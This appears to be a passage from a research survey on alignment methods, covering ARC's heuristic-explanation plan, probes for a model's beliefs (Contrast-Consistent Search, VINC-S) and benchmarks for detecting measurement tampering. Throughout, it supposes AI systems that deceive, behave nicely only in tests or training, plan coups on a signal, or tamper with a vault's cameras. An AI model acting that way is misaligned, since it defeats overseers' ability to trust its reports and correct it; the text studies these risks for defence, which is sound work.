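The same evaluation also removes the highest-scoring documents, retrains the model, and compares the damage with that from removing random documents. Retraining starts from an already trained GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, so it tests the influence of documents added in this later training, not of GPT-2's original training text.

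Retraining takes a lot of compute even on this scale. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers therefore also rely on substitute tests, such as whether the scores help to choose good training data. A method can do well on these tests without predicting what would happen if a document were removed. Direct checks have given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that influence estimates in language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites other work that found such estimates unstable and inaccurate in larger networks.

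Even a perfect influence estimate would show only that a record made an answer more or less likely. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences about Warsaw, a model that had given the wrong capital for the Czech Republic could get it right, because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague". The sentences about Warsaw had therefore influenced the answer even though they contained no information about Prague. Researchers have to study the weights to find out how a record affected an answer.

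In the vault example, tracing influence leads to a record of what the camera showed, which doesn't establish whether the diamond was there. This can still be useful if someone has checked the records. Suppose that on one night in the training data, a thief held a picture of the diamond up to the camera and a guard noted it. If that night has an unusually large influence on tonight's prediction, the owner has a good reason to inspect the vault. Without the guard's note, that night's record would look like any other with a diamond on camera.

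### What behaviour in one setting says about another

Prompt edits and retraining experiments show how a model behaves in the cases that researchers try. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much such observations can reveal about cases nobody has tried. Their results concern an AI agent that chooses between actions, like the system that runs the vault, and they rest on several assumptions:

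- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the setting where it was observed.
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has seen it take every available action.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Each patient also has a blood-pressure reading, which is either 0 or 1. The AI and the observer both know how often each outcome occurs:

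| Reading and outcome | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, healthy | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1, ill | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0, healthy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, ill | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The AI now moves to a hospital where every patient takes another drug that sets the reading to 1. Nothing changes for the 40% of patients whose reading would have been 1 anyway. Of all patients, this group contributes 0.2 healthy ones under A and 0.4 under B. The other 60% would have had a reading of 0, and no observation shows how they respond to either treatment when their reading is 1. All of them might be healthy, or none. The advantage of B over A in the AI's model therefore lies somewhere between

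0.4 + 0 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

and

0.4 + 0.6 − (0.2 + 0) = 0.8.

Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the observations equally well. In one, 80% of patients in the new hospital would be healthy with B and 20% with A, so an AI with that model would choose B. In the other, 40% would be healthy with B and 80% with A, so the AI would choose A.

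The bounds are tighter if the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of patients had a reading of 1 before, and all of them were healthy with B but only half were healthy with A. Then the advantage of B is at least 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A. Observations from several settings also narrow the range. This is a good argument for prompt edits, because each edit adds a setting where the behaviour is measured.

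Weaker assumptions make the range wider. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lower limit for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI instead pursues its own goal, and that goal agrees with the patient's health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the limit falls to −0.64. If the observer knows only that the new setting will differ in some way, past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

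The vault is close to this last case, even though the owner knows exactly what might change. In 10,000 nights of records, nobody held a picture in front of a camera. As the share of past cases with the new condition approaches zero, the range for the difference between two actions widens to its maximum, from −1 to 1. The records therefore put no limit on how the system would compare two plans once a picture is up. The owner could narrow the range by staging nights with a picture. Knowledge of how the system works could also narrow it. The bounds allow for every causal model that fits the observed behaviour, and evidence from inside the system might exclude some of those models.

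## Taking facts about the world as premises for a derivation

Studying a predictor's internals can't reveal the causes of everything it does. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 predicts "Obama". Studying its weights may explain how it arrives at this word, but not why the word is usually right. It is usually right because voters elected Barack Obama president in 2008, for reasons that had earlier causes of their own, and people have written the two words together ever since. The model contains only what it learned of this from its training text.

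Patterns like this are empirical regularities, which a model learns from data and whose cause is in the world rather than in the model. They are a problem for ARC, which hopes to use heuristic arguments to derive a model's behaviour from its weights. David Matolcsi, who worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to think this was where it was most likely to fail. He explained his doubts in a 2025 series of posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. He had noticed that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they could deal with empirical regularities, but they had made little progress on those either.

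### What an explanation may leave out

ARC has to leave some patterns unexplained, and Matolcsi saw no safe way to decide which ones. If it counts as a brute fact about the training data that "Obama" follows "Barack", someone could also treat it as a brute fact that a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. But this behaviour most needs explaining, because the model may be pursuing power and behaving nicely in tests because it predicts that this will help it get some.

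Requiring an explanation for every pattern can also waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and it uses the two facts separately. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A program that searches for the best explanation would therefore try to rediscover Newton's theory, although the model never used it. That could take far more computation than training the model did, and the program might run out of compute before it got to anything dangerous.

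Explaining only the model's own thinking, and not its picture of the world, would require separating the two, which Matolcsi doubted anyone could do. Researchers sometimes need to understand the picture of the world too. For example, if a model would attempt a coup on seeing a certain signal, they need to know what probability it assigns to the signal. And a model's thinking, like human psychology, may contain any number of quirks that the model can't explain either, so the search for an explanation could get stuck there too.

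### Deciding where the effort goes

When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to have a program build the explanation gradually, rather than draw a line between the patterns that need explaining and those that don't. The program would get a computing budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute, and a score for the quality of an explanation. It would start with whatever was easiest to explain and most important according to the score. With luck, it would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Matolcsi called the problem of designing such a score "capacity allocation".

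The score would have to treat "Obama" after "Barack" roughly as an axiom, so that the program gained nothing by investigating it. It would also have to reward the program for splitting "the model behaves nicely in tests" into a desire for power and the reasoning that leads the model to pretend, if that was how the model worked. Matolcsi didn't know how to write such a score. It seemed to depend on what the model understands, and he wasn't sure that "what the model understands" means anything. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what those networks understand.

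A commenter answered that ordinary training already solves a problem of this kind. A network learns to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack", and to derive the falling of apples and pears from something more general, without being told which facts to memorise and which to derive. Training sorts them by reducing the loss. A score for explanations that worked in parallel with training would treat as axioms only what the model treats as axioms. Deception would not be among them, because a deceptive model reaches its behaviour by reasoning.

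Matolcsi was not convinced. Training uses a network's capacity for whatever improves its predictions. An explanation, however, has to uncover scheming even when doing so does not affect performance, while ignoring countless other details that do not affect it either. He could not see how a score would distinguish scheming from those details. This is a strong objection to any score that rewards only performance or simplicity, since neither singles out scheming.

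ARC had also considered working backwards from catastrophic outcomes. Suppose a weaker model that people trust can tell whether any action of a stronger model would be catastrophic, but is too slow to use on every action. Researchers could still treat the two models as one long computation and ask why it so rarely outputs "yes, this is catastrophic". They would then need to explain only the parts of the stronger model that affect this answer. If a third model generated the inputs from random numbers, the question would become purely mathematical, with no brute facts about the world in it.

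But the third model would have learned to generate realistic inputs from real data, so the program might waste its budget explaining why those inputs look as they do. ARC also had no method for tracing the final answer back to the relevant parts of the stronger model. One of Matolcsi's former colleagues at first hoped to postpone the issue. The colleague then agreed that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data, but still expected handling these regularities to be no harder than the rest of the plan, and easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

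### Interpreters, search engines and shop shelves

A model's success can also depend on things it interacts with while it runs. A model that solves problems by writing Python code succeeds partly because the interpreter runs the code correctly. If a model uses a search engine, its success depends on what is on the internet, and if it talks to people, on how they behave. No analysis of the weights can reveal all of this. ARC proposed that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does.

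Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens. Suppose a model believes that an interpreter rounds numbers correctly, but the interpreter has a bug. An explanation that contains only the model's beliefs would show why the model expects to get the right answers, but not why it gets wrong ones.

He had a related worry about explanations that cite someone's goals. He expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. There is often no other short explanation in a world full of people and organisations. But this kind of explanation is useless for the vault. "A very competent system wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will show one" is just as true if the system hangs up a picture of a diamond. Citing the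 goals of people the system hires, or of another AI it builds to do the job, has the same problem.

Christiano's "teleological" explanation, which cites the predictor's training, has the same weakness. Matolcsi never learned how much explanation of this kind ARC would allow.

### Data and computation

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, replied to Matolcsi in the comments. *Returning to ARC* announced Christiano's return that year, and one of its footnotes distinguishes "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery", which is nearly the wording of the reply.

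Christiano granted that ARC's earlier view had been dangerous. In 2025, ARC still expected to accept some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth 9 pawns. Anyone who accepts this without explanation has little reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now wants to derive everything that is purely computational, including the value of a queen, which follows from the rules of chess however long the calculation. Suppose a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent once it has lost its queen. ARC should be able to derive that figure more accurately than it could estimate it by playing out a set of games.

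Only data from an unknown source, such as the text that people write, would still involve facts that nobody can derive. ARC would learn these facts from samples, take them as given, and derive the model's behaviour from them and the weights. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" would therefore be a premise, while the value of a queen could be derived from the rules of chess, although a model may have learned both in the same way.

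This also changes the problem of allocating effort. ARC now wants one explanation, about as long as the model's list of weights, that lets its estimator answer typical questions about the model, rather than a separate explanation for each behaviour that someone considers important. A very specific question might need some extra advice. The many unstructured details would add to the estimator's running time but not to the length of the explanation, so nobody would have to decide which of them to include.

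ARC has bet for years that such an explanation exists and can be found. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano considered a model with 175 billion parameters and hoped that explaining one of its behaviours would take no more parameters than that. A search could then look for the model and the explanation together, matching each small change in the model with an equally small change in the explanation. He knew that explanations could not always be as small as the model. The rules of the game of life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. He answered that a pattern has to appear often to cause a noticeable correlation, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. He called the general claim plausible, but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

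### From "Barack" to "Obama" in five steps

An example with invented numbers shows how the derivation uses its premises. Researchers want to know how often a language model's first choice for the word or punctuation mark after "Barack" is correct.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 3% of the occurrences of "Barack" follow the word "Dear", and a comma always comes next | Premise, learned from the text |
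| In the other 97%, "Obama" comes next 98% of the time | Premise, learned from the text |
| The model's first choice after "Barack" is "Obama", unless "Dear" comes before it | Derived from the weights |
| After "Dear Barack", the model's first choice is a comma | Derived from the weights |
| The model's first choice is correct 98.06% of the time | Derived from the other four steps |

The last step is the sum 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.9806. To explain why the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", the researchers have to follow the calculation from the input through the weights to the output, but they don't have to explain why people write "Obama" there.

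Running the model would have given about the same 98%, with less work. The derivation is more useful when the text changes. In a novel about another Barack, "Obama" might come next in only 10% of cases without "Dear". The researchers can substitute that figure for the old premise, keep the steps they derived from the weights, and calculate that the model will be right 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 = 12.7% of the time. *Returning to ARC* describes a more serious use of the same idea. If researchers know why a model's answers are good in training, they can predict when the answers will get worse. For example, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. "This text comes from training" would then be one of the premises that explain its honesty, and researchers could remove it and work out how the model would behave.

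Christiano expects to represent the real premises as flexibly as machine learning represents anything else, rather than as simple counts, and to train them to predict various intermediate quantities instead of the raw data. Premises can also describe tools. One of his examples is that typing a mathematical expression into the calculator gives an accurate result. This answers Matolcsi's question about whether ARC explains the model's beliefs or its actual success. The premise is about the real calculator, so if it is true, the derivation reaches a conclusion about the model's actual accuracy.

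The Alignment Research Center overview gives a simple case in which a premise improves the estimate. Suppose we know that an input is normally distributed with a known spread, but we don't know its average. We can estimate the average from samples and then calculate what the model does across the whole distribution. For example, suppose the model raises an alarm when a reading exceeds 2, and the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a true average of 0. The true alarm rate is then 2.28%. If we run the model on 1,000 readings and count the alarms, our estimate will typically be off by about 0.47 percentage points. If we use the same readings only to estimate the average, and calculate the alarm rate from that, the typical error is about 0.17 points.

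The improvement comes from assuming that the readings follow a normal distribution. If they don't, more samples will give a more precise estimate of the average but won't correct the calculated alarm rate, whereas counting alarms would still approach the right answer. The overview accepts that some assumption of this kind is probably necessary. It is much harder to know which assumption to make for text that people type into a chatbot, or for footage from a vault.

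### Why "the model is always nice" is too complicated

The division between data and computation doesn't yet exclude the premise that worried Matolcsi, because that premise can be rephrased as a fact about the data. Christiano himself gives the example of inputs drawn at random by a process that discards every input on which the model M isn't nice. If ARC accepted this premise, M's good behaviour would follow immediately, and explaining it would require nothing from the weights.

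Christiano's defence is that ARC prefers simpler facts. A premise that describes this process has to describe M, so it is about as complicated as M. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny share of M's parameters. ARC wants to derive how well M performs from a long list of facts of that size.

A rough calculation shows how strong this preference is. Suppose describing M takes a trillion bits, and a Bayesian learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. Suppose also that M would misbehave on one in 1,000 unfiltered inputs. Each input on which M behaves well then favours the filter by log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits, so the learner would need to see about 700 trillion such inputs before the filter became as probable as ordinary, unfiltered data. Until then, the learner would treat the inputs as ordinary, and ARC would have to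 look for the cause of the good behaviour in M.

This argument holds only if the program that learns about the data has no access to M. Anyone analysing the model has M's weights, and a program that can refer to them can describe the filter in one sentence instead of a trillion bits. ARC would therefore have to keep the two parts of its method separate, or count the full trillion bits whenever a supposed fact about the data mentions the model.

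With that condition, the rule works sensibly on Matolcsi's example. ARC can assume as a premise that polite replies usually follow polite requests in the training text, because this is a simple fact about what people write. ARC would still have to derive the claim that M replies politely, because M may just imitate the pattern in the text or may reason about how to pass a test, and only a derivation from the weights can settle which.

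Christiano admits that sometimes no simpler fact exists. If someone picks a function at random and trains a model on its inputs and outputs, the shortest account of the data is the full list of pairs. The model is then a lookup table, and nothing about it needs explaining. He argues that a model must do more than look up answers before it can be misaligned. It needs machinery for planning, memory and inference, and the computation this machinery performs should follow from a smaller set of facts about the data. This expectation is reasonable, but ARC has not yet shown that it holds for any model trained on real data.

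### Which facts to learn

The problem of allocating effort remains in a milder form, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano would like them to be roughly the facts that the model has learned. The model learned whatever reduced its loss, so he proposes to learn everything about the environment that is needed to predict that loss. He thinks this would cover at least everything the model could have learned. The search also wouldn't have to find Newton's theory of gravity if the model needs only the separate facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, because ARC could take both facts as premises.

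Because of the words "at least", part of Matolcsi's worry remains. Predicting a model's loss also requires knowing where the model goes wrong, and that can require facts the model never learned. In the "Barack" example, the 98% came from the text. If the model has never learned about the other people called Barack, the researchers still have to know how common those people are to predict how often the model fails. A program could easily record their frequency without explaining it, but it's unclear how much information of this kind would be needed to predict a large model's loss.

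The opposite error is more dangerous for the owner of the vault. A fact that made no difference to the loss in training won't be among the premises. No picture was in front of the cameras during the 10,000 nights of training, so no fact about pictures affected the loss. The facts that did affect it are about images, such as that a diamond on camera at dusk is usually still on camera at dawn, which holds even if the diamond is only a picture. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that the learned facts, like anything else produced by machine learning, have to generalise well to new conditions. ARC's method replaces the need to trust that a predictor will generalise with a need to trust the premises.

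This may still be a good trade when the data come from nature, but the Alignment Research Center overview makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading records. A thief who held up a picture on some of the training nights would have poisoned the data, and ARC's derivation would then be valid but rest on a false premise.

Facts about people would presumably be premises too, as with the calculator. Researchers might learn from data that shop staff usually fill the shelves, without analysing anyone's motives. Christiano doesn't extend this to an AI that builds another AI. He agrees with Matolcsi that nobody could take the new system's goals for granted, and adds that the AI that built it would be uncertain about them too. ARC hopes to offer an aligned AI the same techniques for aligning its successors that it offers human researchers, but doesn't promise that the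 AI will succeed.

### A part of the plan that can wait

Christiano says that this part of the plan is not ARC's main focus. He thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a model that works only with a Python interpreter. If ARC fails, he expects it to fail there first. He also rejects the suspicion that ARC is playing a shell game, always moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. In the earlier ARC post, he raised the same suspicion about the step of finding explanations. He answered that a precise definition of an explanation would at least turn the rest into a well-defined search, even if the search proved too hard.

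The new division improves the plan by making it easier to refute, because ARC can no longer respond to a failure on a chess model by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity. But Christiano says in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that the promised test depends on a step ARC can't yet complete even for the simplest networks. The Alignment Research Center overview says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, although in a few months the topic has gone from a problem with no known approach to a series of bounded technical questions.

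Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data. In 2025, Matolcsi had put the chance at roughly zero. By the time of Christiano's update, he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge it. But he had written in his original posts that he would have hope for realistic models too if a single method could explain several different networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

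## Combining consistency with checked labels

Consistency and checked labels have different weaknesses, so each might make up for the other's. A probe that satisfies Contrast-Consistent Search may follow any yes-or-no property, but a few labels rule out most of these. A property unrelated to truth would match 20 labels by chance about once in a million times (1/2²⁰). Labels cover only the cases that someone can check, but a consistency test doesn't need the answers, so researchers can also apply it to the rest.

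Suppose the vault's owner has labels for simple statements about ordinary nights, but none for negated statements or for nights when tampering might have fooled the guards. The two tests would treat four possible probes as follows:

| What the probe follows | Matches the labels | Consistent on unlabelled statements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the date is an even number | No | Yes |
| Whether the diamond is there, but ignoring the word "not" | Yes | No |
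| Whether the diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| What a guard who watches only the screen believes | Yes | Yes |

Either test alone would accept one of the first two probes, but together they exclude both. They don't exclude the probe that follows the guard's beliefs, which is a version of the human simulator. So the combination should help rule out probes that track accidental properties, and help much less with probes that track beliefs that are consistent and usually right but sometimes false.

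### VINC-S

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, and elsewhere tried to build both kinds of evidence into one probe. Its name, VINC-S, stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The probe is a direction w in the model's activations, and a statement's score is how far its activations lie along w. VINC-S chooses the direction with the highest weighted total of four terms:

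- The confidence term is the variance of the scores across different statements. It prevents the probe from giving every statement the same score.
- The negation term is the covariance between the scores of statements and those of their negations, with the sign reversed. It is high when a statement scores high and its negation scores low.
- The paraphrase term is the variance among rewordings of the same statement, again with the sign reversed. It is highest when rewording makes no difference.
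- The supervision term grows with the gap between the average activations of statements labelled true and those labelled false, measured along w.

In symbols, VINC-S maximises

wᵀ(αA_conf + γA_neg + βA_para + σA_sup)w

over all directions w of length 1. Each A is a matrix computed from the activations, and the researchers choose the weights α, γ, β and σ. The best w is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, which a standard algorithm finds directly. Contrast-Consistent Search has no such shortcut, and its results can vary a lot from one run to the next.

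The negation term also helps to explain why principal component analysis (PCA) had done nearly as well as Contrast-Consistent Search. PCA looks for the direction in which the differences between statements and their negations vary most. If A is the score of a statement and B the score of its negation, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Suppose one direction gives two statements the scores 1 and −1, and their negations −1 and 1. Each variance is 1 and the covariance is −1, so the variance of the differences between statements and their negations is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Another direction tracks only the topic, so each negation gets the same score as its statement. If the variances are still 1, the covariance is also 1 and the variance of the differences is 0. PCA on the differences therefore ranks the first direction higher, although it uses no explicit information about negation.

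VINC-S uses labels to compute its supervision term and to determine which end of the direction means "true", since w and −w have the same total objective value.

EleutherAI tested the method on the "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. It trained the probes on Alice's easier questions, then measured how well they identified the correct answers to Bob's harder ones. The table gives the results with uniform prompts, averaged over all model layers.

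| Terms used | AUROC on Bob's harder questions |
|---|---|
| Best settings, all with the confidence term and without the negation term | 0.648 |
| Supervision term only | 0.63 |
| Confidence and negation terms, equally weighted | 0.611 |

The best settings barely beat the supervision term alone. Across all layers, the negation term made results worse, the paraphrase term may have helped slightly, and the supervision term was no better than the confidence term. At the layer researchers would normally choose for a probe, almost every setting with the confidence term did equally well. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

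This is weaker evidence against combining the two sources than it first appears. The team calculated every method's final score by subtracting the negation's score and averaging over paraphrases, which often made a large difference. All the methods therefore benefited from consistency, whichever terms they had used in training. Consistency is also of limited use on this benchmark because Bob's errors can be consistent too. A model that accepts 23 + 45 = 78 can reject the negation of that sum just as firmly. The probes also read the activations at the answer itself, a position that fine-tuning had not prepared the models for.

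### Several measurements of one outcome

Another way to use consistency is to look at agreement between measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where several imperfect measurements are meant to show whether one outcome occurred. The paper came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and draws on ARC's vault example and Christiano's idea of asking why two sensors agree.

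Their design has two sets of cases. In the trusted set, every measurement matches the truth, because the cases are simple enough for people to rule out tampering. The untrusted set covers a wider range of cases, and some of its measurements are wrong, but nobody knows which. A case whose measurements are all positive is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if the measurements are all positive because of tampering. A detector trains without correct answers from the untrusted set, and its score is its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

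One of the four datasets represents the vault as short Python programs. A list holds a diamond object, and the program then runs the actions of a protector and a robber. Three print statements output the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents. In one fake positive, the protector has already altered the shine and text reports, and the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

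In another dataset, the question is whether a program that passes every test is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but would fail on 1 + 2.

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. Two simple baselines were to train a model on the trusted set alone, and to use the confidence with which the model predicted positive measurements. They also tried four less obvious methods:

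- One trains a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some of the measurements and not with others, and the hope is that the probe will also recognise tampering that fooled all of them.
- Another trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives look stranger to the model than real ones.
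- Another removes from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted set with what is left.
- The last retrains the whole model but leaves some untrusted cases out when training its overall verdict.

The disagreement probe is the clearest example of combining the two sources, because it uses trusted cases as examples without tampering and inconsistent cases as probable examples of tampering.

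| Dataset | Measurements | AUROC for predicting one measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Shine, hardness, description | 0.97 | All four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, analysis of transactions | 0.92 | The three probes beat the baselines, and the disagreement probe did best |
| Texts edited under a list of conditions | Positive emotions, predictions, film references | 0.84 | The disagreement probe clearly beat the baselines |
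| Correctness of programs | Results of the tests | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

It is unclear how well the methods did even on the vault programs, because the paper describes them in one passage as falling well short of a probe trained on the correct answers and in its summary of the results as coming close. A further weakness of the stories is that GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the supposed truth. On the stories, the disagreement probe was still far from perfect, and a probe trained only on the trusted set ranked fake positives above real ones more than half the time.

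The failures have at least two possible causes. The model predicted the test results poorly, so it may not have contained the knowledge that a detector needs. The last two datasets also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. In the vault example, such an attempt would be a thief covering one camera and forgetting the other. If every thief either covers both cameras or stays away, the disagreement probe has nothing useful to learn from.

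The datasets were also fixed in advance, so they contained no examples adapted to the detectors. A system that searches for plans with good measurements might find tampering that a detector misses. Roger and colleagues left this case for later work.

### Stress tests of the combination

Fabien Roger also co-authored *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which tested combinations of consistency and labels under harder conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent property in the data, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer.

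The researchers assumed that they had hard questions without labels, easy questions with labels, and a language model trained only to predict text. The methods that used only the hard questions included Contrast-Consistent Search, PCA, and repeated prompting with the model's own earlier labels. For the method that used only labels, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the hard questions. For comparison, they also trained probes and wrote prompts using the correct answers to hard questions.

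They combined these approaches in three ways:

- They trained one probe on the sum of two losses, the loss from Contrast-Consistent Search on the hard questions and the ordinary loss for wrong labels on the easy ones.
- They pooled 128 or 256 probes and weighted each by its AUROC on the easy questions. A probe that scored 0.9 there counted about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6.
- They pooled the same number of probes without labels. They added the probes one at a time, and reversed any that disagreed with the rest of the pool on at least half of the questions.

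The probes in these pools included random directions and the leading components from PCA. The idea behind pooling is that even if truth isn't the most prominent property, it may be one of the next few.

#### Properties more prominent than truth

In the first test, the researchers gave the model two solutions to a school maths problem and had it judge which was more correct. The prompt also included a professor's preference for one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added odd punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

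The methods had more trouble with naturally occurring properties. One dataset labels political claims for both factual correctness and political leaning. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt was about leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, all the methods except the pools of PCA components tracked leaning more closely than correctness.

This exception is the best result for pooling, but it did not carry over to a dataset where the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. There, the PCA pools, like every other method except repeated prompting, tracked whether comments were toxic at least about as closely as whether they were sexually explicit. Someone who had tested the pools only on the political claims would have overestimated them.

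#### Unbalanced data

If most of the vault's records come from quiet nights, true statements that the diamond is missing will be rare. The researchers reproduced this imbalance with maths solutions and with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software.

Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA should perform worse when every example has the same answer. If every claim is correct, all the texts that end in "Yes" are true, so subtracting their average activation should remove the signal for truth along with the effect of the word. Both methods did become much worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

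With the commands, when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. This was the probe trained on comparisons of numbers, which reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the unbalanced data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. So labels alone did better than any of the combinations, but only with the larger model.

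Peculiarities in the command data also make the scores hard to interpret. Canavan and colleagues attribute the poor results on balanced data partly to features such as length, although they describe the safe and malicious sequences as similar in length. They also report that 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, contain at least one command written by a weaker model. A probe could detect this difference and appear to recognise malice.

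#### Questions without a definite answer

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong solutions low, and opinions in the middle.

The researchers measured this as the share of the scores' total variance that comes from variation within the maths scores, with maths and politics weighted equally. If half the maths solutions score 1, half score −1, and every opinion scores 0, the share is 100%. If the opinions also split evenly between 1 and −1, the share falls to 50%. Every method that didn't use correct answers to the hard questions, including the combinations, stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

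Some methods had learned to separate maths from politics, which the researchers attribute partly to how different the two kinds of text are. Repeated prompting instead ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This labelling is consistent, and labels about which number is larger can't correct it.

The combinations sometimes did better than their parts, but none did so reliably across the three conditions. Unsupervised probes had one advantage in the tests, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of a probe meant "true". The tests left out methods that fine-tune the model, more elaborate consistency rules, and models that deliberately interfere with the probes. A simple remedy for unbalanced data would be to guess the labels roughly and resample the data to balance them, but the guesses could be wrong if another property is more prominent or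 if some questions have no answer.

This kind of failure can also go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers. A probe that followed political leaning or a guard's opinion could keep producing confident answers.

### Four standards for a belief

The combinations so far join two tests because each takes few resources to run. Philosophers have asked what a representation inside a model must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, partly in response to their earlier finding that probes for truth failed on negated sentences. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

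| Standard | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare the probe's readings with checked labels on settled facts |
| Coherence | It respects logic and ignores wording | Compare its readings for negations, combined statements and paraphrases |
| Uniformity | The same rule reads it on every subject | Train a probe on one subject, such as cities, and test it on others, such as numbers |
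| Use | The model relies on it to choose its output | Change the representation and see whether the model does its task worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as a starting point for identifying a model's beliefs, although this may seem to assume what researchers want to find out, since a belief can be false. Similarly, someone trying to understand a foreign speaker first assumes that the speaker is usually right about plain matters, such as whether it is raining. Once this has established what the words mean, the listener can discover that the speaker is wrong about other things. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is much harder to tell what a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet.

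Coherence can be tested without checked answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The model should also give the same probability to two wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity is the standard that would let researchers apply a probe to subjects they can't check. The evidence for it is mildly discouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction of truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein expect better methods to find more complicated rules that work across subjects, which would also count as uniform.

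Use is the hardest standard to test. In one example, a model advises someone who must go out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the change is evidence that it relied on the representation. But true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or deceive them, so researchers who don't know its goal may not know what change to expect. No one has thoroughly tested use across different tasks.

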